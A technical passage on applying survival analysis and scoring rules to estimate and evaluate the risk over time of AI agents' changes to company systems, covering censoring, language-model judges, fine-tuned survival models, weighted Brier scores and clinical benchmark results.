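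A fall too large to be noise, such as a two-point fall between averages of 20 replies, calls for new answers instead of a repair. The model has probably understood the two questions differently, so repeating the same prompts won't help. Someone should read the replies, find out where the interpretations differ, and rewrite the question.

Another warning sign is a list that falls overall. If the model answers 98, 94, 95, 89 and 91%, it has almost certainly given the probability of *no* loss, and subtracting each number from 100 recovers the intended probabilities of a loss. Isotonic regression applied to the unconverted list would give a 93.4% risk of a loss at every horizon.

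Asking the model again is also worthwhile when the repair would change a decision. Suppose the company sends every change with a 30-day risk above 5% to an engineer. This change would go to an engineer under the repaired answer of 5.5%, but not under the raw answer of 5%. Asking again also helps when the curve is flat over the period someone is deciding about. A manager deciding on day 90 whether to restore the old setting should ask the model directly about the following nine months.

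## Why censoring cannot enter a zero-shot judgment

Records of what happened after earlier actions usually include right-censored cases, such as a company that reports no loss for three months after shortening its backup retention and then stops answering emails. Unlike fitted survival models, a zero-shot judge has no standard way of using such cases, even though the curve it produces looks the same.

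### What an unfinished record contributes

A fitted model uses an unfinished record through the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded outcomes under a given survival curve. Fitting means looking for the curve with the highest likelihood. A case with an observed event at time t contributes f(t), the event density, which is the rate at which F rises at that moment. If we measure time in days, f(t) is roughly the probability that the harm happens on day t. A case whose follow-up ended at time t without the event contributes S(t). The likelihood is the product of all these terms:

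L = (product of f(tᵢ) over observed events) × (product of S(tᵢ) over censored cases).

A company that closes on day 90 with its data intact contributes S(90 days). This value is high for any curve with little risk in the first 90 days, and it doesn't depend on the curve after that.

This formula leaves out the chance of losing track of a case. *SurvivalPFN* (Qi, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version, in which every record also has a factor for when its follow-up ended or would have ended. These factors don't affect which survival curve fits best if dropping out is unrelated to the timing of the harm among cases with the same recorded features. For example, small companies may be more likely both to lose data and to stop reporting, which is not a problem if the records include company size and the model uses it.

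### A log of 100 actions

Imagine a log of 100 changes that AI agents made to backup settings. Ten cause harm within 3 months. Another 60 have caused no harm by month 3, when their companies stop reporting. The log follows the remaining 30 to month 12, and 6 of them cause harm.

With only two intervals, we can write the likelihood using the hazard h₁ for months 0 to 3 and h₂ for months 3 to 12:

| What the log shows | Actions | Contribution of each |
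|---|---|---|
| Harm by month 3 | 10 | h₁ |
| No harm by month 3, then no more reports | 60 | 1 − h₁ |
| Harm between months 3 and 12 | 6 | (1 − h₁) × h₂ |
| No harm by month 12 | 24 | (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) |

The term 1 − h₁ for the 60 lost actions is S(3 months). Multiplying everything together gives

L = h₁¹⁰ × (1 − h₁)⁹⁰ × h₂⁶ × (1 − h₂)²⁴,

which is highest when h₁ = 10/100 and h₂ = 6/30. The chance of getting through the year is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the 12-month risk is 28%.

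The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival curve from censored records, gives the same answer. For each date with a harm, it calculates the share of actions still under observation that got past that date without causing harm, then multiplies these shares together. The six later harms could fall on any dates after month 3 without changing the result, because no other action leaves the log before month 12.

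Two simpler calculations go wrong:

| Treatment of the 60 lost actions | h₁ | h₂ | 12-month risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 10/100 = 10% | 6/90 = 6.7% | 16% |
| Drop them | 10/40 = 25% | 6/30 = 20% | 40% |
| Count them as safe until month 3 | 10/100 = 10% | 6/30 = 20% | 28% |

Counting the lost actions as harmless replaces their S(3 months) with S(12 months), which assumes nine harmless months that nobody observed. Dropping them discards 60 actions that caused no harm in the first three months, so the early risk looks two and a half times as high as it was.

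Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, works through the case of a constant hazard λ, where the likelihood is highest when λ equals the number of events divided by the total time under observation. If the 10 early harms happen after 1.5 months on average and the 6 later ones after 7.5 months, the log covers 15 + 180 + 45 + 288 = 528 months. The 60 lost actions add 180 months to this total but no events. The estimated hazard is therefore 16/528, or about 3.0% a month, which gives a 12-month risk of 30.5%. This risk differs slightly from 28% because the hazard in the log isn't quite constant.

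The 28% estimate assumes that the 60 lost actions carry the same risk after month 3 as the other 30, so that 12 of them go on to cause a harm nobody records. If companies stopped reporting because their systems were running smoothly, perhaps only 3 of the lost actions caused harm, and the 12-month risk would be 19%. If many stopped because they were in trouble, perhaps 30 did, and the risk would be 46%. The risk could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 60 caused harm, to 76%, if all of them did, and only information from outside the log can narrow that range.

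### Where the correction is missing

A zero-shot judge gets a description of one company, one change and one harm. The sample prompt for Survprompt, the cancer system, also covers a single case. It assigns the model the role of expert oncologist and describes a 58-year-old woman with lung cancer, including the stage, spread and mutations. It contains no other patients, no follow-up times and no mention of censoring.

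In a fitted model, S(t) corrects for unfinished records because it is part of the loss that fitting minimizes (here, the negative log-likelihood). Each censored case shifts the curve towards values that make its safe months more probable. The judge only writes S(t) down as a number. It has no censored cases to fit, and answering a prompt doesn't change its weights.

If the 60 lost companies came back and reported 30 more harms, a model fitted to the updated log would give a different curve. The judge would give the same curve, apart from random variation, because its prompt never included the log.

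The language model's original training used a loss for predicting words. Suppose the training text included an engineer's post saying "three months in, no problems". Training made those words more probable in similar contexts. Fitting a survival model would have included the same post as a factor of S(3 months) in the likelihood. Ordinary language-model training has no such step, so whether the model treats the post as evidence of three safe months or of permanent safety depends on what else it has learned.

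The judge's answer is not necessarily biased. The question is about the harm itself, whether or not a log records it, so a well-informed judge could answer 28%. But if its impression of the risk is nearer 16% or 40%, the procedure will not correct it. Averaging 20 replies only reduces noise, and isotonic regression only puts the answers in order.

### Published survival curves

The strongest reply is that statisticians have already corrected for censoring. Medical journals contain many survival curves, most of which were adjusted before publication. According to *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models*, language models typically recall published summary statistics when asked about survival, because their training doesn't include the raw data. A five-year survival rate recalled from a Kaplan–Meier curve therefore already accounts for censoring.

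For cancer, this probably helps a lot. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that their zero-shot judge also did fairly well on a private hospital dataset, which can't have been in its training text. They take this as evidence that memorised patient records aren't the main explanation. General knowledge of survival rates would carry over to both datasets. Still, the correction is second-hand, so the person asking can't tell which studies the model is drawing on or how well they dealt with dropouts. For a drug that came out two years ago, there is also no ten-year curve for the model to draw on.

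Language models have much less to draw on for new kinds of AI action, because there seem to be no published survival curves for agents' changes to company systems. The training text has incident reports and remarks that a change went well. In the log above, 90 of the 100 companies could truthfully write "no harm so far" at the end of month 3. If the lost actions are like the others, 18 of those 90 changes will have caused harm by month 12, but few people go back to correct an old post.

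The end of the training data makes the problem worse. Suppose agents started making a certain kind of change six months before the model's training text ends. The text can include harms that took nine seconds, like the deletion of PocketOS's database, but it can't include any that took a year. Statisticians call this administrative censoring, because follow-up ends on the same date for every case, no matter when the case started. A model that didn't correct for the cutoff would underestimate the later part of the curve.

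Other features of the text make harm look more common than it is, since people are more likely to write about disasters than about uneventful changes. Suppose 28 of the 100 actions eventually cause a harm. If people write about half of those and 4 of the 72 harmless ones, then 14 of the 18 write-ups (78%) describe a harm. Nobody knows which error is larger for any particular kind of action.

The backup change is an intermediate case. AI agents are new, but human administrators have been shortening retention periods for decades, and some have written about faults that took months to surface. No such record exists for actions without a human precedent, such as sending new standing instructions to thousands of other agents.

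### Follow-up in the prompt

If the change went live 90 days ago and the company has lost nothing since, the prompt should include that so the model can estimate the probability of a loss by day 365 given none by day 90. This information updates the judgment about that company but doesn't correct for unfinished records from other companies.

Describing how the log works can make the model's estimate too low. If the prompt mentions that 60% of companies stop reporting after three months, the model may estimate the chance that a harm *appears in the log* within a year (16%), but the decision depends on the chance that one *happens* (28%). The prompt should therefore tell the model to count any loss that the support team would have confirmed if reporting had continued.

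The prompt could instead summarise the whole log: 10 harms by month 3, then 60 dropouts, then 6 harms among the other 30. A capable model may well correct for the dropouts and calculate 28%, but that correction comes from outcome data and depends on the model using the right method each time. It is safer to calculate the Kaplan–Meier figure first and put it in the prompt as the usual risk for such changes, together with the assumption about the dropouts.

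### Censored examples in the prompt

The prompt could also list individual cases, such as "Change A caused a loss in month 2" and "Change B had caused no loss when reports stopped in month 4". Censoring would then enter the judgment, but the judge would be few-shot rather than zero-shot, because its prompt would include examples with outcomes.

A general language model could treat change B as harmless, ignore it or correctly count it as four safe months, and a single answer won't show which. To find out, a tester can use the log of 100 actions, first giving the model only the 40 complete records and asking for the 12-month risk of a typical change, which should come to about 40%. The tester then adds the 60 incomplete records and asks again. An answer of about 28% means the model is handling them properly, 40% means it is ignoring them, and 16% means it is counting them as harmless.

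### Training on pairs

With enough outcome data, one can adjust the language model itself, usually by supervised fine-tuning. This shows the model many cases with the right answers and changes its weights to make those answers more probable. Censored cases are a problem because they lack a right answer for any horizon after their follow-up ends.

Wei and colleagues explain this with three patients. Patient A has the event at 5 years, patient B has it at 10 years, and patient C is followed for 8 years without having it. If the model has to learn who has had the event by year 9, the answer is yes for A, no for B and unknown for C, so it can't learn from C.

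The LLMSurvival system avoids this by asking which of two patients will have the event first. A had it before B, and also before C, because C was still free of it at year 5. Only the order of B and C is unknown. A pair is usable whenever one patient has the event while the other is still under observation, so C contributes one comparison to training.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two medical problems. For deaths in intensive care, the training set had 6,951 patients, of whom 1,542 died, giving about 6 million usable pairs. To save computing time, they matched each death with up to 30 randomly chosen patients who had longer follow-up, leaving 46,052 pairs. In 78.5% of these, the patient with longer follow-up was censored. For bone fractures, which were rarer, the figure was 95.7%.

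The log of 100 actions has 1,104 usable pairs if no two harms happen at the same moment. Lost actions appear in 600 of them, always paired with a harm from the first three months. The model therefore still learns about later harms only from the 30 actions that stayed in the log.

Wei and colleagues compared LLMSurvival with a Cox model, in which each patient's hazard is a constant multiple of a shared baseline, and with neural versions of the Cox model. The table shows each method's c-index, the share of usable pairs that the method ranks correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

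| Method | Deaths in intensive care | Fractures |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSurvival | 0.776 (0.752–0.800) | 0.742 (0.699–0.783) |
| Cox model | 0.753 (0.726–0.779) | 0.737 (0.694–0.782) |
| Cox-nnet (neural) | 0.770 (0.744–0.796) | 0.684 (0.632–0.728) |
| DeepSurv (neural) | 0.766 (0.739–0.791) | 0.730 (0.682–0.772) |

LLMSurvival comes first on both problems, but its lead over the Cox model is small for deaths and negligible for fractures, and the intervals overlap. An interval for the difference would be a better test, because every method ranked the same patients. The language model itself does seem to help, since the c-index for deaths fell to 0.749 when the researchers replaced it with logistic regression and kept the pairwise method.

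Censoring may also be a problem in the intensive-care data, because the patients who survived were discharged, and doctors discharge people who are getting better. If follow-up ends at discharge, the patients who drop out are healthier than those who remain. Someone discharged on day 2 is then never paired with someone who dies on day 3, although that comparison would be informative.

LLMSurvival produces only risk scores, so getting survival curves takes another step, such as grouping patients by score and calculating a Kaplan–Meier curve for each group. Wei and colleagues did this with two groups. The high-risk group's hazard of death was 4.8 times the low-risk group's, and its hazard of fracture was 4.0 times as high.

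### Copying a Cox model

Another approach handles censoring with a conventional survival model and trains the language model to reproduce that model's predictions. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) did this in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space*, using records of 500 heart-attack patients, 43% of whom died during follow-up. They fitted a Cox model to half of the patients and used it to calculate each one's risk of death within a year. Then they turned each record into a short text ending in "Risk:" and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to continue the text with the Cox model's number, such as 0.2374.

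If a patient's follow-up ended after four months, nobody knows whether that patient survived the year, but the Cox model still gives a one-year risk. This gives every record a training target, so ordinary fine-tuning works.

On the other half of the patients, the language model had an average c-index of 0.756 and a calibration error of 0.071, compared with 0.766 and 0.058 for the Cox model. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the Cox model limits how well the language model can perform. The language model would also reproduce its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher's estimate had left out the 60 lost actions in the log, the language model would learn a risk of 40%.

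Since the copy is less accurate and takes more compute to train, it is useful only if it can do something the Cox model can't. Kuo and colleagues suggest that it could read descriptions from hospitals that record different information, but they haven't tested this. That flexibility would be valuable for AI actions, because the available facts are rarely the same from one action to the next.

### Adding a survival head

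A survival head is a small network attached to a language model. It takes the numbers the model computes to represent a text and turns them into a survival prediction. *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* describes two types of survival head, which use censored patients in different ways.

One type of model predicts a hazard for each interval and learns from rows of zeros and ones, like the fitted model in the first section. A censored patient contributes only zeros. The probability of those zeros is a product of (1 − hazard) terms, which is S(t), so training this type of model also uses the censored likelihood.

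The other type gives each patient a risk score and uses the loss of a Cox model. At each death, the loss depends on how probable it was that this patient died and not one of the others still under observation. Call the scores of Wei and colleagues' three patients a, b and c. When A has the event at year 5, all three are under observation, and the probability is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c)).

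Training makes this fraction larger, which raises A's score and lowers the scores of B and C. C's eight years of follow-up therefore affect the scores even though C's outcome is unknown. When B has the event at year 10, nobody else is left, so the fraction is 1 whatever the scores are.

The experiments used 8,902 cancer cases and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The same model also learned to write a three-year survival probability by imitating a zero-shot model about 20 times its size. With only text as input, the head had a c-index of 0.673 for the hazard type and 0.729 for the Cox type, while the written answers scored 0.637 and 0.621. Training on outcomes clearly helped the small model. But the large zero-shot model scored 0.746 on the same kind of text without any outcome data, so handling censoring correctly didn't make up for the difference in size. The heads scored higher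 than the large model, up to 0.774, only when they also received genetic data, which the large model never had.

### Reading a censored dataset as context

Qi and colleagues' SurvivalPFN takes a whole censored dataset as input and gives a survival curve for a new case without further training. This resembles few-shot prompting, but SurvivalPFN works on tables of numbers instead of text, and its designers trained it for this one task.

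The network is trained on millions of simulated datasets. For each one, a program generates cases with features, a time for the event and a time at which follow-up ends. As context, the network is given the features, the earlier of the two times and which one it was. It then predicts when new cases will have the event, and training scores its predictions against the true times, which the program has recorded. The training loss doesn't need an S(t) term, because no true time is missing. The network learns from the simulated data how incomplete records relate to complete ones. So censoring can enter a prediction through the context as well as through the loss, but the context still has to contain follow-up times.

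Qi and colleagues compared 21 methods on 61 real datasets using five performance measures, and SurvivalPFN had the best median rank overall. Some methods, including random survival forests, ranked higher on the c-index. In a separate comparison, SurvivalPFN outranked four general-purpose neural networks for tabular data on all five measures. Those networks were given only the complete cases, which is the mistake that produced the 40% figure in the log of 100 actions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that mistake, because SurvivalPFN was also trained specifically for survival analysis.

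Its advantage was largest on small datasets, which is encouraging for AI actions because a company may have only a hundred comparable changes on record. But someone first has to convert each change into the same columns of data, and the network can't take a written description of a new proposal as input, as a language model can.

It also depends on the same assumption as the 28%. Qi and colleagues state that their method isn't valid if dropping out is related to when the event happens in ways the recorded features don't explain. A company that stops reporting because it has just lost its data breaks that assumption. The method also needs some cases still under observation at every date of interest. If all 90 unharmed actions had left the log at month 3, the log would contain no information about month 12, and any figure for that date would have to come from elsewhere, such as a zero-shot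 judge's general knowledge.

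## Scoring a curve before all outcomes are known

Suppose two judges assessed the 100 backup changes in the last section's log before the changes went live. One gave every change a 28% chance of causing harm within 12 months, and the other gave every change 40%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate from the log is 28%, so the first judge should get the better score. But 60 of the companies stopped reporting after three months, and leaving those 60 out, the most obvious approach, gives the second judge the better score.

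Researchers use several measures to score survival predictions:

| Measure | What it tests | What the judge must supply | Treatment of cases lost early |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | Whether actions rated riskier cause harm sooner | A ranking | Compared only with actions that caused harm before the loss of contact |
| Brier score | How close F(t) is to what happened by date t | F at one horizon | Cases still under observation count for more |
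| Integrated Brier score | The same, averaged over all dates | The whole curve | The same |
| Single-date calibration | Whether harm follows 5% of the actions given a 5% risk | F at one horizon | A Kaplan–Meier estimate for each risk group |
| D-calibration | Whether harms fall evenly along the predicted curves | The whole curve | Spread over the rest of the curve |
| Absolute error | How far the predicted date is from the real one | A date | An imputed date |

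A curve is usually enough for all six, because F at a chosen horizon gives a ranking and the point where S crosses 50% gives a date. Risk scores without probabilities, like those from LLMSurvival, are enough only for the c-index.

### Ranking

If tied pairs count as half, both constant forecasts have a c-index of 0.5, so the measure doesn't distinguish 28% from 40%. Halving every probability a judge gives also leaves the c-index unchanged.

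In *The C-index illusion*, Da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt a published model of hard-drive failure with a reported c-index of 0.958, which is close to perfect. The model's average predicted chance of failure was too low by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 points at 36 months. The c-index doesn't measure such errors, but it is the usual choice. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 92 recent papers on survival prediction and found that 62 used the standard c-index, while only nine tested D-calibration.

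Lost cases can also bias the standard c-index by giving early harms too much weight. In 86% of the log's 1,104 usable pairs, the earlier harm happened in the first three months. If all 100 companies had kept reporting and 28 had suffered harm, that share would be 39%. The index therefore overrates a judge that spots fast harms but misses slow ones. Uno's c-index, a version of the standard one, corrects for this with the same kind of weights as the Brier score below.

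### The weighted Brier score

With complete records, the Brier score at 12 months is the average of (1 − F)² for actions that caused harm and F² for those that didn't. Inverse-probability weighting adapts it to incomplete records by letting each observed case stand in for similar cases that dropped out. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, give the standard formula. Let G(t) be the probability that a case is still under observation at time t. For a score at horizon t,

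- a harm at an earlier time u contributes (1 − F(t))² / G(u)
- a case still under observation and unharmed at t contributes F(t)² / G(t)
- a case lost before t contributes nothing.

The score is the total divided by the number of cases, including the lost ones. The Kaplan–Meier method can estimate G if we treat the end of reporting as the event and harm as censoring.

In the log, G is 1 up to month 3. Then 30 of the remaining 90 companies keep reporting, so G falls to 1/3 and each of those 30 counts three times. The 10 early harms count once, the 6 later harms count as 18, and the 24 harmless changes count as 72. These add up to 100. The 28% forecast scores

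(28 × 0.72² + 72 × 0.28²) / 100 = 0.202,

and the 40% forecast scores 0.216. Lower is better, so the right judge wins. Here are the results under other treatments of the lost cases, with a third judge who always says 16%:

| Forecast | Weighted | Lost cases dropped | Lost cases counted as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.216 | 0.298 | **0.134** |
| 28% | **0.202** | 0.254 | 0.149 |
| 40% | 0.216 | **0.240** | 0.192 |

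Each shortcut rewards the forecast that the same shortcut produced in the last section.

Haider and colleagues also show how to split a Brier score into a calibration part and a discrimination part. For the 40% forecast, the calibration part is (0.40 − 0.28)² = 0.0144 and the discrimination part is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.2016. The discrimination part is the same for every constant forecast, because none of them separates risky changes from safe ones.

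Even with weighting, a log of this size can't reliably show which of the two judges is better. The 40% forecast would score better if the estimated risk were above 34%, and the 28% estimate has a standard error of about 7 points.

### When the weights are wrong

Counting every remaining company three times assumes that the companies that left are like the ones that stayed. Suppose 40 of the 90 companies unharmed at month 3 are small and 50 are large. Ten of the small ones keep reporting and 4 of them later suffer harm, while 20 of the large ones keep reporting and 2 of them later suffer harm. Each remaining small company should then count 4 times and each large one 2.5 times. That gives 16 + 5 = 21 later harms instead of 18, and a 12-month risk of 31%.

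Weights based on recorded features can't correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. If 30 of the 60 lost companies went on to suffer harm, the true 12-month rate would be 46%. With complete records, the 40% forecast would score 0.252 and the 28% forecast 0.281, but the weighted scores would still be 0.216 and 0.202. Lillelund and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which they knew every event date. As the link between dropping out and the event grew stronger, the model's true integrated Brier score worsened from 0.090 to 0.245. The usual estimates of that score became more biased and could even make the model appear to improve.

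### Averaging over dates

The integrated Brier score averages the Brier score over the whole follow-up period, so long intervals dominate it. Over a year, days 90 to 365 make up 75% of the average and the first day makes up 0.3%. Suppose a judge gives zero until day 30 at the old-copy company, missing the 5% first-day risk, but is right from then on. Its expected score would be only about 0.0002 worse, even though it gave no warning of the first night's clean-up. For actions, reporting the score at each horizon separately is better.

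Scores at different horizons aren't directly comparable either, because an outcome with a 28% chance is harder to predict than one with a 1% chance. Da Silva and Alvares found that a model of when users stop taking part in online communities had larger errors at later horizons. But it beat a Kaplan–Meier baseline at every horizon, and its advantage didn't clearly shrink. A baseline is even more important for rare harms. If the true risk is 1%, a judge that always predicts 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for one that always predicts zero.

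### Calibration at one date and along the curve

To check calibration at one date, an analyst sorts the cases into groups by predicted risk and compares each group's average prediction with its Kaplan–Meier estimate.

D-calibration tests the whole curve. For each harm, the analyst finds the height of the predicted survival curve when the harm happened. If the curves are right, these heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Chen explains that this follows from a general fact about probability distributions. About a tenth of events should happen while the curve falls from 1 to 0.9, another tenth while it falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and so on. A statistical test then compares the number of cases in ten equal bins.

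A lost case counts partly toward each bin its curve had not finished passing through. If contact ends when the curve is at 0.25, the case adds 0.2 to the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to each of the two bins below. Haider and colleagues warn that if many cases drop out at the very start, this spreading makes the bins look even, so any model can pass.

Rare harms cause a similar problem. If 100 changes each have a predicted one-year risk of 6% and are all followed for a year, every unharmed case ends at a height of 0.94, and the test spreads it almost evenly over the ten bins. The judge would pass at the usual 5% level with either 12 harms or none. Comparing the number of harms with the expected 6 is more informative, since a true risk of 6% would produce 12 or more harms less than 2% of the time and no harms about 0.2% of the time.

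D-calibration also assumes that the curve never goes flat, so curves repaired with isotonic regression may distort the test. And a judge can pass the test without distinguishing between cases. In Haider and colleagues' experiments, a model that gave every patient in a dataset the same Kaplan–Meier curve passed on all eight datasets.

### Errors in the predicted date

Absolute error is the easiest measure to understand because it is in days or years, but it can't be calculated directly for a lost case, whose real date is unknown. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to handle this. One is to drop lost cases, which biases the result if those cases differ from the rest. Another is to penalise a prediction only if it is earlier than the last contact, which rewards judges for predicting very late dates.

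Other methods impute a date. One uses the Kaplan–Meier curve to calculate the average event time among cases that got as far as the lost one. The method Qi, Kumar and colleagues recommend uses pseudo-observations, which measure how much one case contributes to the group's estimated average time. With n cases, the imputed date is

n × (average time from all cases) − (n − 1) × (average time without this case).

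They tested the methods on real datasets by removing the censored cases and then hiding some of the known dates. The pseudo-observation method ranked models accurately, and its error estimates were often close to the true error.

These methods suit events that nearly always happen, such as death. For a harm that usually never happens, the imputed date depends mostly on the analyst's cutoff date. Suppose a company lost to follow-up at month 3 has a 20% chance of harm by month 12, and the later harms in the log happen at about month 7.5 on average. With a cutoff at month 12, the company's average imputed time is 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.1 months. With a cutoff at five years and no more harms after month 12, it is 49.5 months.

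Absolute error isn't worth calculating for the backups. Even cancer studies can have trouble measuring it. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues capped imputed dates at 30 years or the longest follow-up in the training data, whichever was shorter. In one group of breast cancer patients, more than half were still alive after 20 years, so most imputed dates hit the cap and the reported error is only a lower bound.

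### Harms resolve first

A question can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at its deadline. At month 3, the only one-year questions in the log that have resolved are therefore the ten where harm occurred early. On those ten questions alone, the 28% forecast scores 0.518, the 40% forecast scores 0.360, and a judge that always says 100% gets a perfect score of 0.

The bias shrinks as more questions resolve but doesn't disappear while new ones keep being added. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a month, and one change from each batch causes harm in each of the following 12 months, so the true one-year risk is 12%. After 18 months, 150 changes have caused harm and 616 have completed a harmless year. Harms make up 20% of these resolved questions, which favours judges that overstate the risk. The simplest fix is to score only changes made at least a year ago, leaving out newer ones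 even if they have already caused harm. Of the 700 changes that old, 84 caused harm, which matches the true risk of 12%.

People may also change their forecasts because of early scoring. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a forecaster who cares more about early scores than late ones does best by overstating the risk. In their simplest case, the event may happen early or late, and the forecaster values an early score 1 + r times as much as a late one. If p is the true probability and q is the part of it that falls early, the best number to report under the Brier score is

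(p + qr) / (1 + qr).

If the true risk is 10%, with 6 percentage points of it falling early, and the discount rate r is 0.5, the best report is 12.6%. For whole curves, the best report is provably at or above the true F(t) at every date. For example, suppose an event is certain to happen within a year and equally likely at any time. A forecaster who values a score at the end of the year at 37% of an immediate one does best to report a 62% chance that the event happens by mid-year, although the true chance is 50%.

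They then looked for this effect on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using forecasts by the same 202 people for 775 events with fixed dates, such as elections, and 798 that could happen early. They adjusted for topic. Among events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% for those with fixed dates and 36.4% for those that could happen early. Among events that could happen early and did happen 70% of the time, the average forecast was 79%. The evidence is observational, so another bias specific to such events could contribute. But in a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as the theory predicts.

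A zero-shot judge is not rewarded for its forecasts, so this incentive to exaggerate does not apply to it. But its users can recreate the problem by choosing prompts or models based on early scores. Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask about fixed dates and score each answer only when its date arrives. A grid of horizons makes this easy, because the company can score every 30-day answer on day 30 and every 90-day answer on day 90.

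### Blocked actions have no outcome

Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 proposed changes and gives 800 of them a 2% risk and the other 200 a 20% risk. The company blocks the 200. Sixteen of the 800 cause harm, as predicted. If the true risk of the blocked changes was 4%, the judge exaggerated it fivefold, but the company can't tell from its records.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways a forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about the actions that might be taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that never will be. Ordinary scores can't reward counterfactual correctness. They can also encourage exaggeration, because a forecaster who is unsure about an action can avoid a bad score by making the action look dangerous enough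 to block.

Weighting can't correct for blocked changes. Each case's weight is one divided by the chance of observing its outcome, so a company with a one-in-three chance of staying in the log counts three times. A blocked change had no chance of producing an outcome, so its weight would require dividing by zero.

The solution is to give every action some chance of going ahead. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes an earlier result about forecasts that guide a choice. Honest forecasts earn the highest average score if every option has some chance of being chosen and the score is divided by the probability of the option chosen. The company could let through a random one in 20 of the changes it would normally block and count each of them 20 times in the score.

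With 200 such changes, that is only ten outcomes. If the true risk were 20%, all ten would turn out harmless 11% of the time, compared with 66% if it were 4%. Ten harmless outcomes would therefore favor 4% but not rule out 20%. The company could reduce the danger by secretly keeping the old backups for those ten, so that it can record what would have been a loss and then restore the files. No such precaution exists for harms that can't be undone, so the company should keep blocking those actions and accept that it can't check the judge's number.

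The judge's forecast may affect the outcomes of even approved changes. If a warning of an 8% risk leads staff to check the backups every week instead of every month, there will be fewer losses and the warning will look exaggerated. Boeken and colleagues show that a conditional forecast avoids this problem if it affects the outcome only through the things it is conditional on. This is another reason to specify the checks in the question, and the company should record any extra checks that staff make.

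### Recalibration

Once enough changes have reached a horizon, the company can use their outcomes to correct later answers. The first step is to compare the judge's average curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) calls this comparison KM calibration and presents a general method for adjusting survival curves after a model has produced them.

Suppose the judge gave every change in the log a 12-month risk of 16%, but the estimate is 28%. Multiplying the odds by 2.04 raises 16% to 28%, and would raise an answer of 5% for a new change to 9.7%. Using the same multiplier at every horizon keeps F from falling as the horizon lengthens. Separate corrections for each horizon may fit better, but they can make F lower at a later horizon than at an earlier one. Temperature scaling can add τ as a second parameter.

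With only 16 harms, even one parameter is uncertain. The 95% interval around 28% runs from about 14% to 42%, so 16% isn't clearly wrong. A partial correction would be reasonable until more outcomes are known. The company should fit the correction on older changes and score it on newer ones, because scoring it on the same outcomes would make it look better than it is. It also needs a new correction whenever the model or the prompt changes. Any correction is an extrapolation for risks high enough to be blocked.

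Multiplying the odds doesn't change the order of the answers at a given horizon, so it can't fix a judge's poor ranking of actions. It also makes the final number depend on censoring, because the correction uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The corrected curve is therefore partly a fitted model, and whoever reports it should disclose that.

### What to report in the meantime

Before the first horizon has passed, the company can report only the curves and how well they agree with one another. It should save the raw answers, the prompt and the model version so that nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome.

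Later, Lillelund and colleagues recommend using several measures, stating the assumptions about censoring and testing how much the conclusions depend on them. For the log, a useful report could read:

Of 100 changes, 10 caused harm by month 3. Sixty companies then stopped reporting, and 6 of the other 30 suffered harm by month 12. If the companies that stopped reporting resemble the rest, the estimated 12-month risk is 28% (95% interval 14% to 42%). Without that assumption, the share of changes that caused harm could be anywhere from 16% to 76%. The judge's forecast of 40% has a weighted Brier score of 0.216, worse than the 0.202 for a constant forecast of 28%. Both scores count each of the 30 cases followed after month 3 three times. Another 25 proposals were blocked on the judge's advice, so their risk remains untested.

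## How language models have done on clinical survival prediction

Most tests of language models on patient survival measure predictions at a single time horizon, such as death within 90 days. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran the most complete test of whole survival curves with Survprompt, the cancer system from earlier sections.

### Survprompt against random survival forests

The test used two datasets, each covering lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic and prostate cancer. MSK-CHORD is public and has about 25,000 patients. The other is private and has about 91,000 patients from Providence, a network of 51 hospitals and more than a thousand clinics in seven US states. A language model extracted the Providence data from doctors' notes, so some of the inputs may be wrong.

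The researchers set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and trained ten random survival forests on the rest, one for each cancer in each dataset. They tried nine OpenAI models and chose GPT-5.6-Sol, partly for its results on a separate group of patients. Their main measure was the average error in years, with imputed dates of death for patients who were alive at last contact. Here are the results for half of the groups, with 95% confidence intervals:

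| Patients | Survprompt's error (years) | Forest's error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 5.52 (5.04–6.07) | 6.58 (5.87–7.25) |
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 2.35 (2.23–2.47) | 2.16 (2.05–2.26) |
| Pancreatic, Providence | 2.93 (2.63–3.27) | 2.77 (2.47–3.12) |
| Lung, Providence | 4.70 (4.51–4.90) | 4.32 (4.14–4.51) |
| Colorectal, Providence | 7.71 (7.47–7.97) | 6.54 (6.27–6.79) |

This is a good result for a system with no outcome data. In three of these groups Survprompt's error was less than 10% larger than the forest's, and for prostate cancer it was smaller, though the intervals overlap.

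The errors are hard to interpret, though. Only 35% of the prostate cancer patients in the MSK-CHORD test died during follow-up. For the other 65%, the error is the distance between the prediction and a date that the researchers had to impute.

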